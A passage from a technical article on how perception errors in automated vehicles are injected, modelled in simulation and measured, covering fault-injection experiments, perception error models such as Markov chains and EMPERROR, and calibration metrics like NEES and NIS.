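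The simulator removes objects that the car could not see and adds ordinary sensor error, then passes the object list to the controller. Every run included this sensor error, so even the 8,695 baseline runs did not have perfect perception. In the other 9,661 runs, the team enabled one of six further errors. The odds of a collision (the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without) were about 0.01 in the baseline runs and 3.09 times as high overall in the runs with injected errors.

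| Injected error | What the controller received | Collision odds relative to baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A list without one of the crossing cars | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) |
| Blind region | A list without any car in a strip 40° to 60° wide on the left | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5° to 25°, left or right | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) |
| Phantom | A list with a car that did not exist | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) |
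| Latency | A list about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) |
| Linear drift | Distances to the intersection all wrong by the same percentage, up to 100% | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) |

The result for linear drift was not statistically significant. Its interval runs from a reduction of a third to almost a tripling, so the experiment does not show whether this error is harmless. Linear drift was tested at only one setting, so it had about 500 runs, compared with about 4,000 for angular drift. The overall figure of 3.09 also depends on how many runs each type of error had, since angular drift accounts for about two-fifths of the runs with injected errors.

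The average for each type hides large differences between settings. A rotation of 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a crash by 7.23, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect, probably because all the traffic came from one side. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Removing or inventing the first car in the line of traffic multiplied the odds by about six. Doing the same with the third car reduced them to 0.24 times the baseline, possibly because the false belief led the controller to choose a safer gap.

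The odds of a collision also depended on how often the error occurred and whether it persisted. In half of the conditions, a new random draw in every control cycle of about 14.5 milliseconds decided whether the error was present. In the other half, one draw at the start decided this for the whole run. The chance of the error in each draw ranged from 1% to 50%. At 1% and 5%, the collision odds did not differ significantly from the baseline, and at 50% they were 8.53 times as high. Errors redrawn every cycle multiplied the odds by 2.34, and errors that lasted the whole run multiplied them by 3.86.

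The second figure understates the danger of a lasting error. Averaged over the five settings, the error had about an 18% chance of appearing at all, so about four-fifths of the runs labelled "permanent" contained no injected error. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often injected errors were active.

The same arithmetic raises a problem with their other measure, the smallest distance between the automated car and the nearest crossing car. This distance averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline runs and 1.73 metres less in the "permanent" runs. If only 18% of the "permanent" runs contained an error and the rest matched the baseline, the cars in the runs with errors would have to come about 9.5 metres closer on average, which is more than the whole baseline distance and therefore impossible. Something besides the active errors must have differed between the two sets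 of runs. The collision results look sounder, because the odds of a collision stayed near the baseline when errors were rare and rose steadily as errors became more common.

Results from one intersection cannot establish a general ranking of errors. No car followed the automated car, so the experiment could not record rear-end crashes caused by braking for a phantom, which may be the main danger of phantoms on a highway. There were no pedestrians, and the controller avoided collisions only by changing speed. None of the six errors changed an object's type or swapped two identities. A more capable system would also use tracking to bridge gaps of a few hundredths of a second, so the flickering errors might harm it less. The Nascimento team say the effect sizes are specific to this scenario and controller. The experiment also does not account for how often each error occurs on real roads, and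 a rare error that is likely to cause a crash may cause fewer crashes overall than a common but less dangerous one.

### Errors that Apollo made by itself

In an earlier experiment, the errors came from the driving software itself. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) describes SimsV, a tool that repeatedly alters a simulated street scene, for example by adding a pedestrian or turning a car round, and keeps the changes that look most likely to expose a weakness. Run on Apollo 7.0, a version of the software from December 2021, SimsV found collisions, needless stops or wrong destinations in 11 of 1,200 rounds.

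The 1,200 rounds were split into four batches of 300, and each round lasted five seconds. One batch used only the camera, one used only lidar, and two used both sensors, with different rules for choosing the next scene. The team then extended rounds in which Apollo had made errors close to the car or its path, to up to 45 seconds. The figure of 11 in 1,200 is not a rate of harm, because the search favoured difficult scenes, which would raise the number, and most of the dangerous situations may have needed more than five seconds to develop, which would lower it. The paper's breakdown also lists eight collisions, one needless stop and four wrong destinations, which add up to 13 rather than 11.

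In one case, Apollo turned left into a deer that it never detected. It did not crash when a pedestrian of normal height took the deer's place. In another case, Apollo detected a pedestrian in only 45% of frames over four seconds. During a few of the frames in which it missed the pedestrian, the planner drew a new path as if nobody were there. Detection became reliable about half a second before the collision, too late for braking to prevent it. This is a simple example of error propagation, in which missing the pedestrian for a few frames caused a lasting change in the plan.

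The wrong destinations had mixed causes. Apollo detected a pedestrian late and slowed down in time, but then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting for them to pass, and ended up in the wrong lane or, in one case, against the kerb. Better detection and a better planner would both have helped.

### Why many mismatches do no harm

With both sensors, Apollo detected pedestrians in about 30% of frames in the median round and cars in about 80%. Few of the missed detections led to a recorded crash, partly because the rounds were short and partly because an error has to pass through several more steps before it can cause harm.

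To be dangerous, a mismatch must change something that the planner uses. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of automated vehicles, lists what this could be: whether an obstacle exists, its position and type, the shape of the lane, traffic signals, the predicted paths of other road users, and the car's own position and route. Even a bad plan may not lead to a bad movement if a later safety check overrides it.

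A missed object is also dangerous only if it is in the way. A car that overlooks a vehicle parked on the far side of the road will usually drive exactly as it would have if it had detected it. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) estimated how much braking or steering each error of three detection systems would require in two large collections of recorded drives. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Even the remaining errors overstate the danger, because the method ignores lanes. In one collection, roughly 90% of the missed cars that seemed to require critical braking were not in the vehicle's path.

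Then there is time to recover. If a car travelling at speed *v* notices a stationary obstacle at distance *R*, and takes *t* seconds to react, it must brake at

*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*))

This is the formula that Kaul and colleagues use for phantoms, with the obstacle at rest. With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h that notices the obstacle at 50 metres has to brake at 2.1 m/s², which is gentle. If it doesn't notice the obstacle until 30 metres, 1.4 seconds later, it needs 3.7 m/s², which is firm but well within its ability. At 15 metres it needs 8.9 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road, and with half the grip it would crash. A detection error and a wrong assumption about the road can therefore together cause a collision that neither would cause alone.

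The danger of a missed object is concentrated in the moment when the car finally has to brake, while the harm from a phantom builds up for as long as the car treats it as real. In one recorded drive, a phantom stayed about 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking it required never exceeded 1.6 metres per second squared, but over the whole period it would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h.

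These estimates come from recordings, in which no planner could respond to the errors. They are useful for selecting cases to simulate but cannot show which would end in a crash. They also depend on what other drivers do next. Suppose a car fails to detect a vehicle ten metres ahead that is travelling at the same speed. The gap stays constant, so the error looks harmless if the test ends there. If the vehicle in front brakes a second later, the same error can cause a collision.

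## How are realistic perception errors put into a simulation?

In the intersection experiment, the experimenters chose the sizes of the errors, such as a rotation of 25° or a delay of 0.58 seconds. The experiment measured how dangerous such errors are, but not how often a particular car makes them. To test a planner with the errors that its own perception system makes, engineers use a perception error model, which adds realistic errors to the simulator's true list of objects.

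Piazzoni and colleagues define it as an approximation of the sensors *S* and the perception software *P* together:

PEM(*W*) ≈ *P*(*S*(*W*)) = *W̃* = *W* + *ε*

As before, *W* is the true list and *W̃* the perceived one. *ε* stands for all the differences between them, including missing and extra objects, so the plus sign is only shorthand. According to *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), the model only has to make the same error as the real system in the same state of the world. It doesn't have to work internally like a camera or a neural network. Engineers can build one from their knowledge of the task, real data or simulated data, as *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) explains.

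### Building a model from recorded drives

In their 2023 paper, Piazzoni and colleagues built a model of perception errors from nuScenes, which contains 1,000 recorded drives of 20 seconds each. They replayed the recordings through Apollo's perception software and logged its detections. They used the dataset's labels, which mark objects twice a second, as ground truth, so any labelling mistake enters the model as a perception error.

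The team then matched reported objects to real ones, allowing up to 10 metres between them. If Apollo places a pedestrian 8 metres from their true position, the model learns a detection with an 8-metre error. With a limit of 2 metres, the same data would count as a missed pedestrian and a phantom object.

Perception software makes fewer mistakes on the drives it was trained on, so an error model fitted to those drives would produce too few errors. To avoid this, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, split their training drives in half and trained the perception software on one half and the error model on the other.

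Errors also depend on where an object is and how much of it is visible to the sensors. Piazzoni and colleagues divided the area around the car into cells 10 metres deep and 30° wide, and split each cell by the four visibility bands in nuScenes. They estimated the errors separately for each combination, so a pedestrian in full view 15 metres ahead has a different chance of detection from one 45 metres away and mostly behind a van. Each 10-metre ring adds 48 combinations, some with few or no examples. A smoothing method moves the estimates for these combinations towards the average of the neighbouring cells. The team left weather, another possible condition, to future work.

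For position, the model stores the typical error in distance as a proportion and the error in direction as an angle. A 5% error is half a metre for an object 10 metres away and 2.5 metres for one 50 metres away.

Finally, the simulation must account for time, since a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely. Piazzoni and colleagues represent this with a Markov chain, where the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the model detected it at the previous step. They estimated these chances by counting cases in the data. For example, if the software had just missed an object in 200 cases and missed it again in 160 of them, the estimated chance of a repeated miss is 80%.

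Suppose a detector runs ten times a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in five particular consecutive frames, or half a second, is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the overall miss rate is still 10% but a miss follows a miss 80% of the time, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 4%. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. A planner tested only with independent misses would almost never face a half-second gap in detection, even though the overall miss rate is the same.

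The chain's probabilities are valid only at the time step of the data they came from. If a miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the average run of misses lasts five steps. That is 2.5 seconds in nuScenes, which is labeled twice a second, but half a second in a simulator that applies the same probabilities ten times a second.

Once the model is fitted, each step of the simulation goes like this:

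1. The simulator passes the true object list to the error model.
2. For each object, the model looks up the distance, direction and visibility, and whether it detected the object at the previous step.
3. The model decides at random, using the fitted probabilities, whether to detect the object. If it does, it draws a position error and adds it to the true position.
4. The planner receives the resulting list and chooses an action.
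5. The simulator moves the car and the other road users, which changes the distances and visibility for the next step.

The car's own driving therefore affects its later errors. If the car slows down early, the pedestrian stays in a more distant cell, where misses may be more common. Engineers can also add a delay. *CoPEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2022) does this by applying the error model to the true list from, for example, half a second earlier.

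### From random noise to context

A simpler approach is to add random noise to objects' true positions and drop some objects at random. Wong and colleagues, most of them at Uber's self-driving unit, tested whether this is good enough by comparing five ways of imitating a real system that detects road users and predicts their paths. Using recorded drives, they gave a planner the real system's output and then each imitation, and compared the resulting plans. The table gives the results for a planner that chooses both manoeuvres and paths. The last column is approximate and is derived from the paper's published scores.

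| Imitation | What the errors depend on | Distance between planned positions after 3 s | Share of real-output collisions reproduced | False collisions per 100 real-output collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Nothing, since perception is perfect | 9.5 cm | 58% | 10 |
| Gaussian noise | Chance alone | 15.9 cm | 93% | 169 |
| Multimodal noise | Chance, with a more realistic spread | 18.0 cm | 94% | 271 |
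| Actor noise | Each object's size, position and movement | 7.0 cm | 64% | 10 |
| Context noise | The whole scene, including the map and hidden areas | 5.6 cm | 74% | 14 |

A "real-output collision" is a recorded scene in which the planner would have hit something when given the real system's output. Simple noise gave worse plans than no noise. This is partly due to how the comparison works. If the real system's error and the simulated error are independent and equally large, the average squared difference between them is twice that between the real output and the truth, so even noise with the right spread would look worse than perfect perception in a frame-by-frame comparison. But this doesn't explain the false collisions. With Gaussian noise, the planner had about 2.6 times as many collisions in total as with the real output, so a tester would have judged it far too harshly. Perfect perception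 gave about two-thirds as many collisions as the real output, and context noise gave almost nine-tenths as many.

A neural network generates context noise from a set of overhead drawings of the scene. For an adaptive cruise control planner, simulation with this noise reproduced 74% of the collisions, compared with 32% for simulation with perfect perception. The 32% is doubtful because the paper also reports a 53% overlap between the two sets of collisions, and the overlap can't be larger than the share reproduced.

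Piazzoni and colleagues used their 2023 model to compare sensors, fitting one version to Apollo with only a front camera, one with only lidar, and one with camera, lidar and radar. They ran each version 500 times in three simulated situations. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the camera-only car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, while the other two versions never did. The camera-only car detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position estimates were so inaccurate that the planner did not predict a collision. The 10-metre limit for matching detections to real objects may have contributed, because it is loose enough to count some misses as large position errors.

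The camera-only car also came within a metre of a slower vehicle ahead in 61.6% of runs. The figure fell to 59.0% when a pedestrian was present too, because Apollo drove more slowly with two obstacles around. Detection rates alone would not have revealed these results.

The team had no real car with the same camera to compare with, so it is unknown whether one would do as badly. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) could make a direct comparison because their detector also worked on simulated data. They tested one planner on the same routes in the CARLA driving simulator with a lidar detector, with an error model fitted to that detector, and with perfect perception. The planner hit other vehicles 60 times with the detector, 63 times with the error model and 23 times with perfect perception. The median time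 between collisions was 41 seconds with the detector, 63 with the error model and 471 with perfect perception. The error model therefore overestimated this time by about half, while perfect perception gave a time more than ten times too long.

In another of their tests, a vehicle changes lanes and reveals a parked car. With both the real detector and the error model, the planner braked as hard as it could 13.5 seconds into the run. With random position and speed noise but no missed detections, its hardest braking was only 38% as strong and came 5.5 seconds later. The missed detections caused the late, hard braking, so noise alone could not reproduce it.

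### EMPERROR, a learned model of whole scenes

The models of Sadeghi and Piazzoni treat each object separately, but real detectors also make mistakes that involve several objects, such as reporting one car twice or reporting a whole row of parked cars as facing the wrong way. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) models these patterns with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. In this model, each object in the scene can affect the errors of every other.

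The model is generative, meaning that it can produce many different sets of detections for the same scene. Its formula is

*P*(*B* | *S*, *M*) = ∫ *P*(*B* | *S*, *M*, *Z*) · *P*(*Z* | *S*, *M*) d*Z*

*B* is the detector's output, *S* is the true state of the objects, and *M* is the map. *Z* is a set of hidden variables that describe a pattern of errors. The model samples a pattern that is plausible for the scene, then turns it into a list of detections. During training, an extra part of the network used the detector's actual output to infer the pattern that would explain it, and the rest of the network learned to generate similar patterns from the scene and map alone.

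The model starts with one candidate detection for each real object, which it can shift or suppress. It also has 128 spare candidates that belong to no object, which it can turn into false detections. Removing the spare candidates made the match between the model's output and the detector's about a third worse.

Hanselmann and colleagues fitted a separate version of EMPERROR to each of three camera-based detectors on nuScenes. Compared with the best of the simpler models they tested, EMPERROR reduced the mismatch with the real detectors' precision (the share of detections that are correct) by 26%, 32% and 15%. They then gave both real and simulated detections to a planner that had learned from human driving and plans three seconds ahead. Its plans led to collisions at similar rates, 3.2% to 3.4% with the real detectors' output and 3.4% to 3.6% with the most typical errors from EMPERROR.

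The team also searched the hidden variables for errors that would make the planner crash, keeping each variable within three standard deviations of its average. This raised the collision rate by up to 85%, from 3.4% to 6.2%. The errors that caused these crashes were no larger than the detector's ordinary ones. Because they were chosen to cause crashes, the 6.2% doesn't estimate how often the planner would crash in normal driving. The test was also open-loop, meaning that it checked each plan against a recording in which other road users could not react and the car could not use later observations to correct its mistake.

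### From fog and rain to missed objects

Models fitted to recordings can only reproduce conditions that occur in those recordings. Fei and colleagues, from Volvo Cars, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the driving-software company Zenseact, instead start from the physical causes of camera errors. Their model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. The value of each quantity *Xᵢ* is a function of its direct causes plus some random variation:

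*Xᵢ* = *gᵢ*(causes of *Xᵢ*) + *εᵢ*

In one chain of causes, an object is missed because it has too little contrast with its background, like a black car in front of a black wall. Distance, fog, and drops or scratches on the lens reduce the contrast. In the dark, the camera's electronics also add noise to the image. The network then applies rules of thumb from experiments and the literature to the ratio of contrast to noise. Detection usually fails if the ratio is below 3 and usually succeeds if it is above 6.

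Blur from raindrops on the lens or hot air above the road smears an object's edges, so it appears larger or smaller than it is. A camera system that judges distance by apparent size will then misjudge how far away the object is. If a car 50 metres away looks 10% larger than it should, the system will put it at about 45 metres.

Merged vehicles result from the way detection software removes duplicate boxes. A detector often draws several boxes around one object, so the software keeps the box with the highest confidence score and deletes any other that overlaps it too much. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. When one car partly hides another, their boxes may overlap enough for the software to delete a real car's box. The network then removes one car from the list and changes the size and position of the other.

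In the tests described earlier, the driver-assistance system handled the short detection gaps caused by darkness, but it braked unnecessarily after the network merged two vehicles into one. Judged by average detection rates, darkness would seem the greater danger.

With this design, testers can increase the fog and trace its effect on braking, even if they have no recordings in fog. But the size of that effect is uncertain until Fei and colleagues calibrate the network's probabilities on real sensor data. They conclude that the injected errors bring simulated results closer to physical behaviour, but the three scenarios don't test this because they compare the network only with ideal sensing.

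### How long the errors last

The harmless gaps in the darkness scenario were short. In earlier experiments, reported in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) found that the length of a gap matters much more than the overall detection rate. They varied both while Apollo followed another vehicle. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only up to a rate of about 75%. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

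*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that, for one controller on a highway, when the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, the car braked 0.6 seconds late on average and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object.

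Many error models would rarely produce a long gap in detection. The model in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) draws each perceived state from the current true state alone, and EMPERROR also takes only the current scene and map as input. Such models can still produce long gaps if the object is somewhere the detector nearly always misses it. But if the detector misses half of all pedestrians in some situation, the model will make a pedestrian flicker in and out of detection, whereas the real detector might lose them for a whole second.

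Independent errors can also make a test too hard. Suppose a detector runs ten times a second and its position errors have a standard deviation of 30 cm. If the errors are independent, two successive errors typically differ by 42 cm, which looks like a speed of 4.2 metres per second that a tracker has to smooth away. If each error instead keeps 95% of the previous one, with enough new noise to hold the standard deviation at 30 cm, the false speed is only about 0.9 metres per second. But the position then stays wrong in the same direction for a second or more, and smoothing doesn't help. A test with independent errors can therefore make a planner brake needlessly for jitter that the real system doesn't have, and can let it pass without being exposed to the real system's lasting offsets.

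In Piazzoni's Markov chain, the chance of missing an object depends on whether it was missed in the previous step, but the model still draws a new position error at every step. It also omits identity errors, which can be serious. In the 2020 experiments, Apollo received a correct detection of a crossing pedestrian in every frame, but the simulated tracker sometimes treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Apollo handled frequent short interruptions easily when the obstacle was already in the car's lane, but not when the planner had to predict that somebody would enter it.

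### Phantoms and the limits of fitting

A model that only alters or removes real objects cannot create phantom ones. Sadeghi's and Piazzoni's models both have this limitation, and it affected Sadeghi's results. The car completed 82% of its route on average with the real detector and 94% with the error model, partly because the real detector sometimes reported street furniture as road users, which disrupted the planner. The car completed 91% with perfect perception, so the error model was no better than perfect perception at matching the real detector's route completion.

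The networks of Wong and Hanselmann can produce phantoms, but realistic ones are difficult to produce. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that something other than a road user, such as a pole or a sign, often causes a phantom, so the model needs information about the scenery as well as the list of objects.

An error model is also valid only for the perception system it imitates. Hanselmann and colleagues write that detection errors are "individual to the specific model architecture and weights". Retraining a detector changes its weights, so engineers should check or refit the error model after every update. In a sensor comparison by Piazzoni and colleagues, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with one error model and in none with another, with the same planner, street and pedestrian. Because the error model can change the result this much, a tester who used an outdated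 one could get the wrong verdict.

Similarly, an error model fitted to data from dry days will return dry-day detection rates even in a simulated storm. Collecting the missing data is difficult, even on a test track with artificial rain. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that testers usually describe such rain by its nominal intensity or by a measurement at a single point, which makes it hard to relate to real rain. They measured the drops at 45 points in an area of only 2.4 by 7.2 metres, and used lidar readings to work out which real rainfall would have a similar effect. An error model labelled "heavy rain" needs this kind of check before its detection rates can be applied to real roads.

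### Why not simulate the sensors instead?

Testers could avoid many of these problems by rendering camera images and lidar scans and running the real perception software on them. The software then produces its own errors, including phantom objects and lasting misses, and testers don't have to fit a new error model after each update.

But running the real detector on simulated sensor data is slow. In the parked-car test, Sadeghi and colleagues needed 1.64 seconds per frame with simulated lidar and the real detector, and 0.09 seconds with the error model. They ran both on a laptop processor, and a graphics processor would reduce the difference. The amount of computation also rises with the number of sensors. In *CoPEM*, a car receives data from 20 other sensing units along the road and on other vehicles, and simulating them all in detail could quickly become infeasible.

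Rendering doesn't guarantee realistic errors either. Wong and colleagues point out that a car's cameras, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors would all need simulated signals that agree with one another, so realistic-looking images are not enough. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* tested ten image generators on three perception networks. Whether a network relied on the same parts of the scene in synthetic and real images was at most weakly related to how closely the images, or the network's outputs for them, matched. A phantom object detected in a rendered street may therefore have no counterpart on a real one. To find out, testers need data on real phantoms, which they would also need to build an error model.

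*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving. It grouped their measurements into four kinds (sensing and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes), and only 61 studies reported more than one kind. Most of the studies therefore can't show whether more realistic sensor data also lead to more realistic crashes.

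Testers can combine the two methods by running thousands of variations with an error model and rendering a sample of them. In Sadeghi's comparison, for example, the difference in completed routes revealed the missing phantoms. The comparison could not reveal errors in the rendering itself, because the error model was trained on the same simulated lidar scans and would reproduce any unrealistic mistakes the detector made on them.

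## How is a mismatch detected and measured?

Suppose a stationary van is 22 metres ahead of a car, and the car's belief state puts it at 30 metres. The simplest measure of this mismatch is the error, the true value minus the estimate, which is −8 metres. Over many runs, testers usually report the mean error, which shows whether the estimates are too high or too low on average, and the root mean square error, which shows the typical size of the errors. A sensor that reads 8 metres too long half the time and 8 metres too short the other half has a mean error of zero and a root mean square error of 8 metres.

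Neither figure takes account of how sure the agent was. A planner can allow for an uncertain distance by braking early, but it has no reason to do so if the belief state gives 30 metres as almost exact. (All of this assumes that testers can read the agent's beliefs, which is harder when they are inside a neural network, as a later section explains.)

### Comparing the error with the stated uncertainty

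Normalised estimation error squared, or NEES, compares the error with the uncertainty that the agent itself reports. For a single quantity with error *e* and stated standard deviation *σ*:

NEES = *e*² / *σ*²

If a car misplaces a van by 8 metres, its normalised estimation error squared (NEES) is the squared error, 64, divided by the variance the car reports. With a reported standard deviation of 0.5 metres, NEES is 64 / 0.25 = 256. With 5 metres, it is 64 / 25 = 2.56. When an agent reports its uncertainty correctly and its errors follow a bell curve, NEES stays below 3.84 in 95% of cases. The car is therefore overconfident in the first case, where NEES is far above that bound, but not in the second.

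For several quantities at once, such as a position and a speed, the formula becomes

NEES = *e*ᵀ *P*⁻¹ *e*

where *e* is the list of errors and *P* is the covariance matrix, which contains the stated variances and the extent to which the errors vary together. With *d* quantities, a correct agent's NEES averages *d* and follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of *d* squared bell-curve errors. The 95% bound is 3.84 for one quantity, 5.99 for two and 9.49 for four.

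A single value within the bound is weak evidence that the agent is well calibrated. Testers therefore repeat a simulation many times with fresh sensor noise and average NEES across the runs at each time step, as *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes. With 50 runs and one estimated quantity, a well-calibrated agent's average falls between 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of cases. An average of 2.56 would therefore show overconfidence, although a single value of 2.56 does not. An average below 0.65 would mean that the agent overstates its uncertainty, which could make a car keep more distance from objects than it needs to. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026) instead reports the percentage of time steps at which NEES is within the 95% bounds for a simulated dancing robot.

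A high NEES has two possible causes, as Yan, Zhan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch*. The agent may understate the random scatter of its errors, or its errors may all be shifted in the same direction. Suppose the stated standard deviation is 0.5 metres. If the true scatter is 1 metre, NEES averages 4. If the true scatter is 0.5 metres but every estimate is shifted by 0.87 metres, NEES again averages 4. In the first case engineers should correct the stated uncertainty, and in the second they should look for a miscalibrated sensor or a wrong motion model.

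Two faults can cancel out in the NEES. If the agent with the shifted estimates stated a standard deviation of 1 metre, its NEES would average exactly 1, the ideal value, even though its estimates were still biased. Yan and colleagues therefore test for bias first. They divide each error by the stated uncertainty, then flip the signs at random, typically a thousand times or more. If the real errors lie much further to one side than the flipped ones, the estimator is biased. They then subtract the average error and check the remaining scatter. In simulations of six situations, the full method, which also uses two other scores, gave the correct diagnosis 80% to 100% of the time. On real data from a radio positioning system, it found a bias and an overstated uncertainty that did not show up in the NEES.

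### A test that needs no ground truth

Before each reading arrives, a Kalman filter predicts what the sensor will report. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the innovation, *ν*. Normalised innovation squared, or NIS, is

NIS = *ν*ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *ν*

where *S* is the covariance that the filter expects the innovation to have, given the uncertainty of its prediction and the noise of the sensor. If the filter's assumptions are right, NIS also follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each measured quantity. Piché (2014), in *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency*, points out that engineers can apply the test while the system runs, on real data and without knowing the true state.

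NIS can miss a constant sensor error because it compares each reading with a prediction based on earlier readings, often from the same sensor. Suppose the car is also stationary, 22 metres from the van, and its only radar reads every distance 8 metres too long, with random noise of 2 metres on top. The readings scatter around 30 metres. After 16 of them, the filter's estimate is close to 30 metres and its stated standard deviation has fallen to 2 / √16 = 0.5 metres. The next reading will also be near 30 metres, so the innovations look normal and NIS averages about 1. NEES, which uses the true distance, is about 256. Further readings reduce the standard deviation without correcting the error, so after 64 readings the standard deviation is 0.25 metres and NEES is about 1,024.

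Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel (2026) describe an overconfident filter in *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*, which simulates tracking a drone by the echoes of 5G phone signals. Normalized innovation squared (NIS), which checks the filter's predictions against its measurements, was 0.55, well below the expected 3, and so gave no sign of the problem. Normalized estimation error squared (NEES), which checks its estimates against ground truth, was 23.29, when a correct filter would have averaged 4. The range estimates had a steady bias of about −8 metres, yet the filter's estimated uncertainty shrank.

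The two tests can also disagree on real drives, where human labels substitute for ground truth. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) tested several trackers on View-of-Delft, a collection of recorded drives. For one tracker, a standard type of Kalman filter, NIS for position averaged 2.6 and NEES averaged 249, when both should have been about 2. The median NEES was only 5.9, so a minority of very bad estimates raised the average, even though the paper excluded the highest 5% of values. These figures show severe overconfidence but not its cause, which could be a constant bias.

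NIS can also look too good because of how trackers select readings. They usually discard readings far from the prediction, which probably belong to some other object, and choose the nearest of the rest. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that this selection lowers NIS even when all the filter's assumptions are correct. For example, if a tracker of a single quantity discards the 5% of readings with the largest innovations, a correct filter's NIS averages about 0.76 instead of 1. Tuning the filter until NIS averaged 1 would make it overconfident.

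### Scoring a probability

NEES doesn't work for a question such as whether a pedestrian is present, because the answer has no distance from the truth. Testers can instead take the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what was actually there:

log score = −ln *p*(truth)

The logarithmic score is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms, and lower is better. If a pedestrian is present and the agent gave that a 2% probability, the score is 3.9 nats. The score falls to 0.7 at 50% and 0.05 at 95%. A probability of zero gives an infinite score, which is appropriate because no later evidence could correct that belief.

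The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent gets the best average score by reporting the correct probabilities. Its average over many cases can therefore reveal a misspecified model. In the fog example from the first section, the agent put the probability of a pedestrian at 1.2% after each silence from the detector, when the correct probability was 7.6%. Over all 925 silent approaches, the average score is 0.35 nats for the agent's probability and 0.27 for the correct one.

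The same idea works for distances if testers use the probability density that the agent assigned to the true distance. The table shows this for the van, with a third car whose estimate has a standard deviation of 50 metres.

| Stated standard deviation | Error | NEES | Log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 8 m | 256 | 128.2 |
| 5 m | 8 m | 2.56 | 3.8 |
| 50 m | 8 m | 0.03 | 4.8 |

The third car has the lowest NEES, but its belief is so vague that a planner could hardly use it. Its log score is worse than the second car's because the log score depends on precision as well as calibration.

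### Scoring a list of objects

When a belief state lists many objects, testers must first decide which entry refers to which real object. Suppose two pedestrians stand 10 and 12 metres ahead, and the car reports pedestrians at 11.2 and 13.4 metres. If the tester pairs the closest two first, the report at 11.2 metres is matched with the pedestrian at 12. The other pedestrian and the other report are then 3.4 metres apart. If the tester accepts matches only up to 2 metres, they count as one missed pedestrian and one phantom.

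The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. It matches 11.2 with 10 and 13.4 with 12, so the car has detected both pedestrians, with errors of 1.2 and 1.4 metres. Any unmatched real object counts as missed, and any unmatched report counts as a phantom.

Testers then summarise the result. Recall is the share of real objects that the car detected, and precision is the share of its reports that were real. Average precision combines the two over every confidence threshold the detector might use. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) is a weighted combination of average precision and the errors of the matched boxes in position, heading and other properties. The tracking metric GOSPA instead adds the distances between matched pairs to a fixed penalty for each missed or phantom object. The tester chooses the penalty, which sets how many metres of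 position error are as bad as one missed pedestrian.

Most of these scores ignore how long each gap in detection lasts, which can matter more than the number of misses. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* therefore also uses a version of NDS in which half the score depends on the longest gap in an object's detection.

### High scores that still end in a crash

Even with that correction, a high score does not guarantee safe driving. The 2023 paper searched for errors that get the best possible score while still making a simulated car break a driving rule, for example by colliding. The search has three stages:

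1. Hide one vehicle from the planner for the whole run. If the car crashes, that vehicle matters.
2. Shorten the period in which the vehicle is hidden, by repeated halving, until the car only just crashes.
3. Restore some of the missing detections, with small errors in position and heading, and keep each change that raises the score if the car still crashes.

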